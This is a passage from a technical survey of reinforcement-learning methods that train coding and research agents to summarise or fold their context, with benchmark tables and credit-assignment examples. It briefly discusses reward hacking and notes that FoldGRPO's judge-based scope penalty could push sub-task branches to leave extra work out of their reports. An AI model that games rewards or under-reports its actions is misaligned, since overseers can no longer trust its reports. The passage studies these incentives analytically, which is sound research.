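The first entry is $(1 - 1/30{,}000)^{30{,}000}$, which is very nearly $1/e$. For the first token of the relay, the final reward now has a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.51 without the correction. A token 50,000 tokens from the end of one unbroken attempt would also get 0.19, so the corrected weight matches the token's real distance from the result.

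The factor is positive and the same for every token in the segment, so an output with a positive advantage keeps a positive advantage, and the order of the outputs within the segment does not change. In the earlier example of careful and careless notes, the gradient was 0.075 in favour of careful ones. Multiplying it by 0.37 gives 0.028, so one step of training still favours careful notes but raises their probability from 0.5 to 0.507 instead of 0.519.

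The correction changes the balance between segments, which all update one set of weights. An early segment's signal includes the luck and mistakes of every successor, and scaling it down keeps that noise from obscuring the cleaner signal of the last segment. The correction does not make it any clearer which notes are better, because the random error in the gradient shrinks in the same proportion as the signal.

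Between relays, the factor is less neutral because it depends on how much the successors wrote. A summary followed by a quick success is reinforced more strongly than one followed by a slow success, which adds some pressure towards whatever lets the relay finish sooner.

Li and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to credit assignment over the full relay. An exact calculation would link the critic's last prediction in one window to its first prediction in the next, and would reduce credit only for later changes in the prediction. If the agent found the fault in `dates.py` and the predicted chance of success jumped, the tokens just before the jump would keep full credit for it, however long the relay continued. The method's factor instead shrinks this nearby credit along with the distant reward.

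They argue that without the factor, early segments receive too much credit. With $\gamma = 1$ and an accurate critic, this isn't true on average, because the uncorrected advantage already has the right expected value. Any benefit must come from reducing noise or protecting against the critic's errors. The factor also makes the model learn early work and summaries more slowly than it would with the exact gradient, so experiments are needed to determine whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

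### Results on coding tasks

Li and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, after teaching the larger model to imitate attempts by GLM-4.7. They tested on the same 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks as before and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard tasks in a command-line terminal. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three evaluation runs. Every model uses compaction during the test.

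| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 13.5 ± 0.9 | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 ± 0.5 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |
| With compaction, summary tokens left out | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 0.0 | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 21.7 ± 2.8 |
| CompactionRL in full | 56.0 ± 0.4 | 20.2 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

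The third row is the most informative about what a model learns from a relay reward. In that run the model wrote its own summaries and continued from them, but the trainer ignored the summary tokens when updating the weights. On SWE-bench Verified, this run already had most of the gain, four points for the smaller model and nearly five for the larger. Training the summaries as well added 1.5 and 1.9 points, or three to four tasks out of 200. On Terminal-Bench, the models did about as well without summary training as before any reinforcement learning, and summary training added 7.8 and 4.5 points. The model could learn to work from summaries with or without summary training, but how much it gained from also learning to write them varied a good deal by task.

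In the experiment that changed only the summarizer, the best one, Qwen3.5-27B, scored five points higher on SWE-bench Verified than GLM-4.7-Flash's own summaries, without any training. Full CompactionRL training produced a gain of 5.5 points.

The standard deviations come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The paper reports only one thing about that variation, that CompactionRL performed similarly when repeated with two random seeds. The paper's first version reported slightly different scores for GLM-4.5-Air, 66.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 24.5% on Terminal-Bench.

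Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with parts of the method removed one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also trained the model with SUPO's method, using one advantage per relay and a similar amount of computation.

| Training of GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO's method | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without token-level loss | 60.0 | 21.3 |
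| CompactionRL without the cross-segment factor | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CompactionRL in full | 66.4 | 26.2 |

With a plain average over segments in place of the token-level loss, the model was no better than before reinforcement learning, even with the other parts of the training method in place. Dropping the cross-segment factor lowered scores by 3.4 and 3.7 points, a smaller loss but larger than the spread between evaluation runs. In this case, then, the benefit outweighed the slower learning in the early segments.

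SUPO gained two points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. The comparison does not isolate the effect of uniform credit, because one method also uses a critic and the other a group average. SUPO had done much better in tests by Lu and colleagues, which used search tasks and other models.

Li and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air solved fewer tasks when trained with a longer window and no compaction than when trained with CompactionRL. The longer window held 160,000 tokens, twice the normal budget, and was meant to fit a full attempt. The model trained this way solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in its long window, against 66.4% for CompactionRL with compaction, and 22.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, against 26.2%. Attempts with compaction had the advantage of using up to 320,000 tokens in total, but each of their windows was half the size.

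The gains were weaker when compaction was off. In a single window of the usual size, CompactionRL lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.5% to 43.7%, according to the first version of the paper, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 50.0%. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.8% before training, and afterwards 57.3% in the first version and 59.1% in the revised one. But both models improved on Terminal-Bench in a single window. In the window of 160,000 tokens, the compaction-trained GLM-4.5-Air reached 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 64.0% for the model trained for that window. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method. One possible cause is that the trained model uses more tokens for reasoning at each turn, which is wasteful when no fresh window will follow.

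The trained GLM-4.5-Air was not very sensitive to the compaction settings. Allowing one compaction instead of three lowered its score by about a point, and cutting the budget to 32,000 tokens per window lowered it by 3.4 points. Removing the last two steps from the rebuilt context lowered it by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the summary alone contained nearly everything the successor needed.

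### What training did to the summaries

During training, GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed when the trainer updated the model on summary tokens, and shorter when it did not. Since the two runs differed only in this respect, this is some evidence that the final reward acted on the summaries themselves. The model trained on its summaries also made fewer tool calls and compactions per task, as one would expect if successors had less to rediscover.

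Longer summaries could still be worse. To check, Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, grade summaries from 79 of the 200 SWE-bench tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared CompactionRL with a model that was trained without compaction and compacted only during the test. The judge read each summary along with the work before and after it, and graded it three times.

| Criterion | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
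|---|---|---|
| Task requirements preserved | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state recorded accurately | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failures and rejected approaches recorded | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps correct and specific | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Useful for continuing the work | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The average difference is 0.22, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.02 to 0.42, only just excludes zero. The share of very poor summaries, those graded 0 to 2, fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. The smallest improvements, 0.10 each, were in the record of failures, where a note about the failing leap-year test belongs, and in usefulness to the successor, which is closest to what the final reward ought to encourage. However, a judge's grades are imprecise, and usefulness is hard to judge from a single continuation.

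The weaker summaries made recurring errors. Some recorded that the tests had failed but gave the wrong cause. Others described a temporary debugging change as the finished solution, or declared the task complete because the tests passed, even though an explicit requirement was unmet. In one case, the model trained without compaction reported an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had succeeded. Its successor kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and failed. On the same task, CompactionRL's summary listed the failed attempts to write a file and how they had corrupted it, and its successor repaired the file and finished the task.

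### ECHO: credit for the turns that were carried forward

CompactionRL still spreads credit over everything in a segment. A useless search in the first window gets the same factor as the search that found the answer, and only the critic can distinguish them. A free-text summary doesn't help the trainer because it doesn't record which earlier turn each fact came from. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changes the form of the memory so that the trainer can trace facts back to those turns.

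After each tool result, the agent writes one sentence about what it found. The harness stores the sentence with the turn number and a short form of the command. When the 32,000-token window fills up, the model receives a list of all these records and picks at most eight to keep. The new context contains the task, the chosen records and the records of the latest three turns. The other records stay in storage, and the model can choose them when the window fills up again.

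The choice also decides who gets credit. If the relay succeeds, the trainer reinforces

- every token the model wrote in the final segment
- the original actions of the earlier turns whose records are in the last rebuilt context
- the one-sentence findings from those turns
- the text in which the model made its selections.

All other tokens get nothing. Suppose that in the accounting example turn 4 opened `dates.py`, turn 6 read an irrelevant settings file and turn 11 ran the leap-year test. At the boundary the model keeps turns 4 and 11, and the successor fixes the bug. If two of eight attempts succeed, this attempt's advantage is +1.73. Turns 4 and 11 each get the full advantage and turn 6 gets zero. SUPO would have rewarded all three turns equally.

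Xie and colleagues set negative advantages to zero, so failed relays contribute no gradient. They do this because a failed attempt may have inherited a misleading record, or a good one that the successor misused. Clear notes are therefore no longer penalized when an attempt fails for another reason, but training also never directly discourages bad notes.

The method assigns credit using only the last rebuilt context. If turn 4 led to turn 11 and the final selection kept only turn 11, turn 4 goes unrewarded. Xie and colleagues call this a final-trace approximation and plan to follow the whole chain in later work. The method also doesn't distinguish records the successor used from those it only received. A useless record in a successful context earns the same credit as the decisive one, and so does the decision to keep it. The limit of eight keeps this problem bounded.

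On BrowseComp-Plus, with a 32-billion-parameter model, ECHO answered 43.4% of the held-out questions, against 36.1% for SUPO and 28.9% for GRPO in a single window. There were only 83 questions, so these scores correspond to 36, 30 and 24 correct answers, and the six-question gap between ECHO and SUPO is weak evidence. The difference in turns was clearer, with SUPO using 62.5 per attempt by the end of training and ECHO 45.3. With a smaller model, SUPO's turns kept increasing until its accuracy had fallen to 13.3%, while ECHO's accuracy stayed at around 35%.

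A better test of the credit rule keeps ECHO's memory but gives every token the usual shared advantage. Xie and colleagues ran the trained models, without further training, on other benchmarks covering multi-part questions, coding and research. Full ECHO averaged 40.2%, the version without credit routing 35.6%, SUPO 34.8% and GRPO 33.6%. Without credit routing, ECHO lost most of its lead over SUPO on these tasks.

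### Citations, repeated continuations and training only the last segment

If a model's own selections decide its credit, it can get credit for everything by marking everything as important. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Self-Credit*. Their agent writes ordinary summaries, but each summary cites the earlier turns that supplied its evidence. The trainer then compares citations across attempts at the same question, treating two searches as the same turn if they returned largely the same documents. In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit, and more still if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed one does. If failed attempts cite it too, the extra disappears. A turn cited by at least two failed attempts and no successful ones gets a stronger penalty.

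Uncited turns keep the normal advantage, so this is a milder intervention than ECHO's. Yin and colleagues report that their models with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 8.5 and 5.6 points higher, respectively, on BrowseComp-Plus than the strongest baseline. The baselines included SUPO and ECHO, and the test again had 83 questions.

Another approach is to measure a stretch's contribution by running the task again. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge picks a stretch of an attempt that may have been decisive, and the trainer starts new continuations from just before and just after it. If the later starting point leads to success more often, the stretch gets a bonus on top of the shared advantage. *ContextPilot* similarly trains intermediate contexts on the results of the branches that start from them. These measurements come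 closest to the definition of an advantage, but each one requires extra rollouts.

After their agent collapsed under uniform credit, Ma and colleagues trained only the last segment of each relay. They left the earlier segments out of the gradient, so no summary was trained on the result that followed it. The agent, which had fallen from 60.4% to 51.7% under uniform credit, now reached 65.2%, and its use of the memory tool stayed stable. This may have worked partly because an agent that never clears its context window eventually overflows it. The overflowing segment is then the last one, and the trainer penalizes the failure.

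## Sub-tasks folded back into a main context

Folding a sub-task back leaves the main thread's context in place, whereas a successor working from a summary has little other information. When a branch returns its short message, the main thread still has the task, its own reasoning and the instructions it gave the branch, so it can detect a missing answer and request it again.

### How Context-Folding rebuilds the context

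In Context-Folding, a method Sun and colleagues introduced in October 2025, the agent opens a branch with a call that contains a label of a few words and a prompt with detailed instructions for the sub-task. The agent is supposed to plan in the main thread and do token-heavy work, such as searching and reading files, inside branches.

The accounting repair could take ten steps. Let $a_i$ be the model's response at step $i$ and $o_i$ the reply. The main thread reads the bug report ($a_1$) and opens a branch to find the fault ($a_2$). The branch searches the code ($a_3$) and returns a message naming `dates.py` ($a_4$). The main thread opens a second branch ($a_5$), which edits the file ($a_6$), runs the tests ($a_7$) and returns a report of the failing leap-year test ($a_8$). The main thread takes the last two steps.

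Before each response, a fixed rule $\mathcal{F}$ cuts the inside of every finished branch out of the history. For a question $q$, the probability of the whole attempt is

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \prod_i \pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q,\, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i})\big)$$

where $\tau_{<i}$ is everything before step $i$. The trainer applies the same rule when it calculates the gradient, so it scores every token against the context the model had when writing it.

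| Response | Context after the task |
|---|---|
| $a_3$, search in the first branch | $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2$ |
| $a_5$, main thread opens the second branch | $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4$ |
| $a_7$, test run in the second branch | $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4, a_5, o_5, a_6, o_6$ |
| $a_9$, main thread decides what to do next | $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4, a_5, o_8$ |

The replies $o_4$ and $o_8$ carry the branches' messages. At $a_9$ the main thread has both messages and both of its own instructions, but no search results, edits or test logs. The rule $\mathcal{F}$ has no trainable weights, so it drops out of the gradient, as the context reset does in SUPO. The training software stores each branch as a separate sequence that begins with the context the branch inherited.

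Folding also saves computation. A model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and when a branch returns, the harness can reuse the results stored before the branch opened. Compaction can't reuse most of them, because it rewrites the text near the start of the context.

### The penalties in FoldGRPO

Sun and colleagues first tried training on the final result alone and found two problems. The agent did long searches in the main thread until it ran out of room, and it often failed to return when a sub-task was done, carrying on with the next part of the work inside the same branch. Their training method, FoldGRPO, adds a term $Q$ to the reward for individual tokens:

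$$\tilde{R}_{i,t} = \min\big(1,\, \max(0,\, R_i + Q_{i,t})\big), \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{\tilde{R}_{i,t} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the final result of attempt $i$, 0 or 1, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the final results in the group. The adjusted reward $\tilde{R}$ always stays between 0 and 1. $Q$ is zero except in these cases:

- When the main thread exceeds half of the context limit, all its tokens get $-1$, except those in turns that open a branch. This encourages the agent to move heavy work into branches.
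- When a branch does work outside its assigned sub-task, all its tokens get $-0.2$. A small model, GPT-5-nano, decides this from the branch's prompt and its returned message.
- When a tool call fails, the tokens of that turn get $-1$.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. A normal token in a successful attempt then has an advantage of +1.73. This falls to +1.27 if the token is in a branch that went beyond its sub-task. If it is in a main thread that grew too long, the advantage falls to −0.58, the same as for a token in a failed attempt. The penalties don't affect failed attempts, which already have the lowest reward allowed, 0, so a failed attempt with tidy branches is treated the same as one with no branches.

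The judge for the scope penalty reads only the prompt and the message, so it can more easily catch a branch that does extra work and reports it than one that does the same work and leaves it out. That could encourage less complete messages. None of the penalties checks whether a message contains what the main thread needs, so training for that comes only from the final result.

### Results against long windows and summaries

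Sun and colleagues trained the same 36-billion-parameter model in each set-up, using 680 BrowseComp-Plus questions for research and 740 repair tasks for software engineering. They tested the resulting agents on 150 other BrowseComp-Plus questions and all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives success rates in percent before and after reinforcement learning. The ReAct agents keep their full history, and the summary agent compacts its history when its window is full.

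| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GRPO | 32K | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| ReAct, GRPO | 327K | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summary, GRPO | 32K × 10 | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folding, GRPO | 32K × 10 | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32K × 10 | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

With the same training algorithm, folding beat summaries by 4 points on research (six questions) and 1.4 points on coding (seven tasks). The penalties added another eight research questions and eight coding tasks. (The paper's text gives their gain on research as 7.7 points, but its table gives 5.3.) Each of these differences is small for tests of this size, though all are in the same direction. The full method's 9.3-point lead over summaries on research is harder to attribute to chance.

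The folding agent scored 8 points higher on research than the agent with the 327,000-token window, but solved only three more coding tasks. The benefit on coding is therefore that it did about as well with a window one-tenth the size. Sun and colleagues also compare their agent with larger models, including GPT-4.1 at 64.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 61.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. That comparison favors the folding agent, which had trained on hundreds of questions from the same benchmark.

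They also measured how the agent used its branches:

| Training | Finished within the limit, research / coding | Branches that stayed in scope, research / coding | Main-thread tokens, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% / 78.1% | 77.4% / 47.3% | 12,195 |
| GRPO | 73.8% / 61.2% | 76.2% / 41.9% | 22,285 |
| FoldGRPO | 93.5% / 96.2% | 89.5% / 75.4% | 7,752 |

Training with ordinary GRPO made the agent solve more tasks but manage its context worse. Its main thread nearly doubled in length on research questions, and it ran out of context more often. The reward for the final result reinforced searches that led to answers, but it evidently gave too weak a signal about whether to do them in the main thread or in a sub-task. FoldGRPO reversed this, which is expected because it penalizes those habits directly. Its gain in success rates is better evidence that the habits mattered.

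The trained agent could also open more branches than it had in training. When Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one task, it used 32.6 branches on average, while its training tasks needed at most ten. A version that could run several branches at once read more pages (110 versus 80) but scored about the same (61.3%). Sun and colleagues suggest that these questions need a deep search along one path more than a broad search.

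### Learning when to summarize

FoldGRPO relies partly on a hand-written rule, a limit of half a window, to teach the agent when to fold. Another approach is to let the agent choose when to fold and then measure how well it does afterwards. The measurement has to be fairly precise, since the search agent that Ma and colleagues trained with uniform credit almost stopped clearing its window.

The agent in *ContextPilot* (August 2026) has separate tools for deleting a message, replacing it with a summary, compressing it, and folding the whole history into a searchable index. It can also write to and retrieve from a long-term memory. No fixed threshold triggers these tools during training, though the agent loses reward if it exceeds its context limit or makes an invalid call. Each edit to the context ends one segment and starts another.

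The final answer can be a misleading measure of how well an agent manages its context, as two attempts by an earlier agent show. In the first, the agent searched repeatedly without taking notes and got the right answer. In the second, it saved notes, deleted old search results and reread its notes before answering, but got the wrong answer. Giving every step in an attempt the same credit, based on the final answer, would reinforce the habits of the first attempt and discourage those of the second.

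*ContextPilot* deals with this by running extra continuations from the points where an edit seems to matter most. For each question the trainer first collects eight complete attempts, with up to 64 segments among them. It then ranks the agent's context-management calls by a score that adds two quantities: the relative change in the length of the context, and how much less certain the model is about its next tokens than it was at the start of the attempt. From the highest-ranked calls it goes back one step and samples new continuations, until it has 128 segments. The reward of an intermediate segment $S$ is the average over all complete attempts that pass through it:

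$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(S)|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}(S)} R(T)$$

In the accounting example, the successor finishes the repair with probability 0.6 after careful notes. A single continuation gives a reward of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Averaging four independent continuations cuts this to 0.24. In practice the reduction is smaller, because continuations that separate late share most of their path and the random outcomes along it.

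On four sets of web research questions, *ContextPilot* averaged 38.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one, against 36.3% and 49.1% for SUPO trained on the same 1,000 questions. This small lead mixes the effect of the credit rule with that of the extra tools. A comparison on long-document questions, which keeps the tools the same, separates them better:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
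|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model only | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| GRPO | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| GRPO with extra continuations | 67.4 | 59.4 |
| Extra continuations and averaged credit | 69.4 | 61.0 |

The figures are percentages averaged over four test sets. Averaged credit added 2.0 and 1.6 points to the gains from the extra continuations. Searching and reading made up about half of the agent's tool calls early in training, and that share fell as the agent planned, saved notes and cleared its context more often.

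*ReSum* (June 2026, unrelated to the search agent of the same name) is a method for mathematical reasoning that compares continuations from the same point with and without a summary. In a preliminary test, its developers cut off failed solutions partway and had the model continue each one 100 times, with and without a phrase such as "in summary" at the cut. The phrase raised the share of correct continuations by up to 30%.

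In training, the model first writes four solutions to a problem. If a solution contains a summarizing phrase, the trainer removes the phrase and has the model continue from there without it. In other solutions, the trainer inserts a summarizing phrase at a random point and the model continues from there. Repeating this gives sixteen solutions. A solution earns 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of up to 0.2 for containing summarizing phrases, even if its answer is wrong.

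The trainer then compares each solution's reward $R$ with two groups, the solutions with summaries and those without, and adds the results:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu_{\text{sum}}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}} + \frac{R - \mu_{\text{no}}}{\sigma_{\text{no}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. *ReSum* presents this as a way of judging whether a summary helped, but every solution to a problem goes through the same calculation, so two solutions with equal rewards get equal advantages whether or not they contain a summary. The push towards summarizing therefore comes from the bonus and from summaries being more common in correct solutions.

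With *ReSum*, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 37.6% for GRPO and 39.8% for the best competing method, and its solutions were 18.6% shorter than that competitor's. Accuracy fell to 38.9% without the continuations that remove a phrase and to 40.7% without those that insert one. These results are weaker evidence about relays than the name suggests, because the earlier text stays in the window after a summary and the model never has to work from the summary alone. The list of phrases also includes "wait" and "alternatively", which mark second thoughts more often than summaries. *ReSum* trains a habit of pausing to review, which an agent that has to choose when to compact would also need.

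### What a branch gets credit for

A branch in Context-Folding gets credit based on the parent's result, and FoldGRPO does not score whether the branch completed its own sub-task. The signal is therefore right only on average, as with notes in a relay. For example, a branch that correctly names `dates.py` gets a negative advantage if the main thread later spoils the repair.

In both arrangements, the incentivized episode continues after the instance ends. But a successor depends on its predecessor's summary far more than a parent depends on a branch's message. If a summary omits the failing leap-year test, the instance that saw the failure is gone, and the successor may never learn of it. If a branch's message omits it, the main thread still has the instruction to repair the program and run the tests, and it can open another branch to check. A poor message should therefore do less harm, on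 average, than a poor summary, and the final result should be a weaker training signal for writing messages. A message is also easier to write than a summary, because the branch starts with the parent's whole context. It knows what the result is for, and its reader has the same information.

The scope penalty adds a restriction that a relay reward lacks. Suppose the agent opens a branch only to find the fault, and the branch also fixes it. The fix helps the parent, but if the attempt succeeds, the branch's reward is 0.8 instead of 1. When two of eight attempts succeed, 0.8 is still far above the average, so training makes the extra work more likely. When seven of eight succeed, the average is 0.875, so the penalty lowers the branch's advantage from +0.38 to −0.23, and training makes the extra work less likely. On tasks the agent usually solves, FoldGRPO therefore trains a branch to finish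 its assignment and stop, even where going further would have helped the parent. A predecessor trained only on a relay reward has no assignment smaller than the task itself, so it is rewarded for anything that raises the successor's chance of success.

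## Training signals that do not depend on a successor's success

Under a relay reward, the successor's luck and mistakes add noise to a summary's score. A trainer can avoid some of this noise by scoring the summary on something other than the successor's success. One option is fidelity, which is how closely the successor's behaviour matches what the model would have done with the full history. Another option comes from research on reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through behaviour its developers would reject. An overseer scores each step before its results are known, and later events do not affect the score.

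### Measuring fidelity in RECAP

Jiang and colleagues built their method, RECAP, on the principle that a good summary leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The successor writes every token from the compacted context. The trainer still has the full context, so it can calculate the probabilities that the same model would have given to the next token if it had seen everything. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference:

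$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the compacted context, and $q(v)$ is its probability given the full context. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and largest when the successor often writes tokens that would be unlikely given the full history.

The distortion of a summary $m$ adds up this divergence over the successor's tokens:

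$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s_j) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the full context, $\tilde h$ is the compacted context containing $m$, $\sigma$ is the successor's segment, and $s_j$ is the text between the boundary and the successor's $j$-th token. The sum ends at the next boundary or at the end of the task.

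In the accounting example, suppose the successor either runs the leap-year test first or declares the repair finished. With the full history, the model would run the test with probability 0.8. After careful notes it does so with probability 0.7, and after careless notes with probability 0.1. Treated as a single choice, the distortion of the careful notes is

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx 0.03$$

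and that of the careless notes is about 1.15. The trainer can rank the two kinds of notes without knowing whether the repair eventually succeeds.

The measurement is also noisy, because the trainer samples only one continuation per summary and compares probabilities only for the tokens the successor wrote. One time in ten, the successor with careless notes runs the test anyway, and the estimate for that choice is $\ln(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.08$, which makes the careless notes look better than perfect notes. Averaging over the many tokens of a segment reduces this noise.

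### Training the writer and the reader of a summary

The distortion depends on the weights in two ways, since the same model writes the summary and then acts on it. The gradient of the objective $J_{\text{comp}} = \mathbb{E}_m[-D(m)]$ therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{comp}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[-D(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h)\big]}_{g_{\text{sum}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[-\nabla_\theta D(m)\big]}_{g_{\text{post}}}$$

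The summary term $g_{\text{sum}}$ is an ordinary policy gradient with $-D(m)$ as the reward. Every token of the summary gets the same advantage, which is $-D(m)$ minus the average reward of summaries at the same position in the other attempts at the task.

The term $g_{\text{post}}$ holds the summary fixed and changes how the successor acts on it. Jiang and colleagues simplify it by treating the text that the successor wrote as given, which ignores the way new weights would lead to different text. Each token $a$ of the successor then has the advantage

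$$A = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h, s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde h, s)}$$

This is self-distillation, in which the model with the full history acts as a teacher for the same model with only the summary. The trainer keeps the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. Each token gets credit only for its own ratio, not for the ratios of later tokens. Jiang and colleagues compare this to using a discount factor of zero.

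When the notes are careless, a successor that declares the repair finished gets an advantage of $\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx -1.50$, and one that runs the test gets $\ln(0.8/0.1) \approx +2.08$. The notes omit the failing test, so the successor can't learn to respond to it, but it can learn a general habit, such as running the tests after a boundary before relying on a claim that the work is done.

RECAP adds these signals to the relay reward. The total advantage of a token is $A^{\text{task}} + \lambda A^{\text{comp}}$, where $A^{\text{task}}$ is GRPO's usual advantage and $A^{\text{comp}}$ is the distortion signal. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for research questions and 0.03 for coding. When all eight attempts at a task fail, $A^{\text{task}}$ is zero, but the distortion signal still trains the model.

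The signal also covers a shorter span than the relay reward. A summary is scored only on the segment that follows it, so distortion after a second boundary doesn't affect the first summary's score. The teacher at the second boundary reads the first summary as part of its history. If that summary left out the failing leap-year test, the test is missing from both sides of the comparison, and only the task reward can still penalize the omission.

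### RECAP's results

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 problems in each domain. The agent had a 32,000-token context window and could compact its context up to three times. They tested it on 150 other BrowseComp-Plus questions and all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and ran versions with a 128,000-token window for reference. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over four evaluation runs.

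| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7 ± 3.1 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |
| GRPO, task reward only | 32K, compaction | 58.2 ± 1.5 | 46.8 ± 1.4 |
| RECAP | 32K, compaction | 62.8 ± 3.9 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |
| None | 128K, full history | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 49.8 ± 2.1 |
| GRPO, task reward only | 128K, full history | 63.8 ± 3.0 | 55.5 ± 1.2 |

RECAP leads GRPO by about seven questions on BrowseComp-Plus, where RECAP's score varied by several questions between runs. On SWE-bench Verified it leads by more than 20 tasks, and scores varied less. RECAP closed most of the gap with the long-window agent on research questions and half of it on coding. It also held up better with smaller windows, scoring 60–63% on BrowseComp-Plus at every size from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

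The coding result depends heavily on $\lambda$. Jiang and colleagues tried four values, which scored 51.1%, 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8% on the SWE-bench test. Two of these scores are slightly below plain GRPO's. The team chose $\lambda$ using a separate validation set of 100 problems, where the best value beat the runner-up by one problem. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four values scored between 60.0% and 62.8%, so the gain there is less sensitive to $\lambda$.

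They also added each term to GRPO separately. Summary lengths are in tokens.

| Added to the task reward | BrowseComp-Plus | Summary length | SWE-bench Verified | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2 | 1,146 | 46.8 | 158.9 |
| Summary term | 56.7 | 1,788 | 47.9 | 180.3 |
| Self-distillation term | 60.3 | 468 | 47.1 | 142.3 |
| Both | 62.8 | 709 | 51.1 | 145.6 |

The summary lengths are for BrowseComp-Plus and the tool calls for SWE-bench Verified. The summary term alone lowered one score and raised the other, each by about as much as scores vary between runs. It also made the research summaries more than 50% longer, probably because copying more of the history into the summary is an easy way to make the successor act as if it had seen that history. Self-distillation alone helped on research questions and shortened the summaries, which suggests that much of the benefit there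 came from training the model that reads the summary. Li and colleagues similarly kept most of their gain on SWE-bench Verified when they left summary tokens out of the gradient. But RECAP's gain on SWE-bench Verified appeared only when Jiang and colleagues combined the two terms.

### What a fidelity signal rewards

The distortion signal trains a successor to act as its predecessor would have acted, whether or not that solves the task. Suppose the first instance has wrongly concluded that the leap-year test is faulty and would delete the test if it continued with its full history. A summary that passes on this conclusion has low distortion. A summary that reports only the failing test might lead the successor to look again and find the real error, but it has high distortion because the successor no longer acts as the predecessor would have. The task reward is higher for the second summary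 if it leads to success, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two signals.

Fidelity is therefore a good target to the extent that the full history leads to good behaviour. It did for Qwen3.5-4B, which before training did better on both benchmarks with the full history than with summaries. But training a model only to copy the full-history agent gives it no incentive to do better than that agent, whereas a relay reward does. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GLM-4.5-Air solved more tasks when trained with compaction than when trained with the whole attempt in one long window.

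A fidelity signal also trains an instance on effects outside its own context window. The trainer scores a summary by how closely the successor's behaviour resembles the predecessor's, rather than by what the successor achieves, so the writer still gets credit for influencing what another instance does.

### FoldAct and the inputs a model writes for itself

In *FoldAct* (2025), Shao, Miao and colleagues use nearly the same divergence to keep training stable. They note that a summary changes the inputs on which the model trains. An update to the model's weights doesn't change the files an agent reads, but it does change the summaries that the next instance receives. They describe a cycle in which poor summaries cause failures, training on those failures makes the model worse, and the worse model writes poorer summaries.

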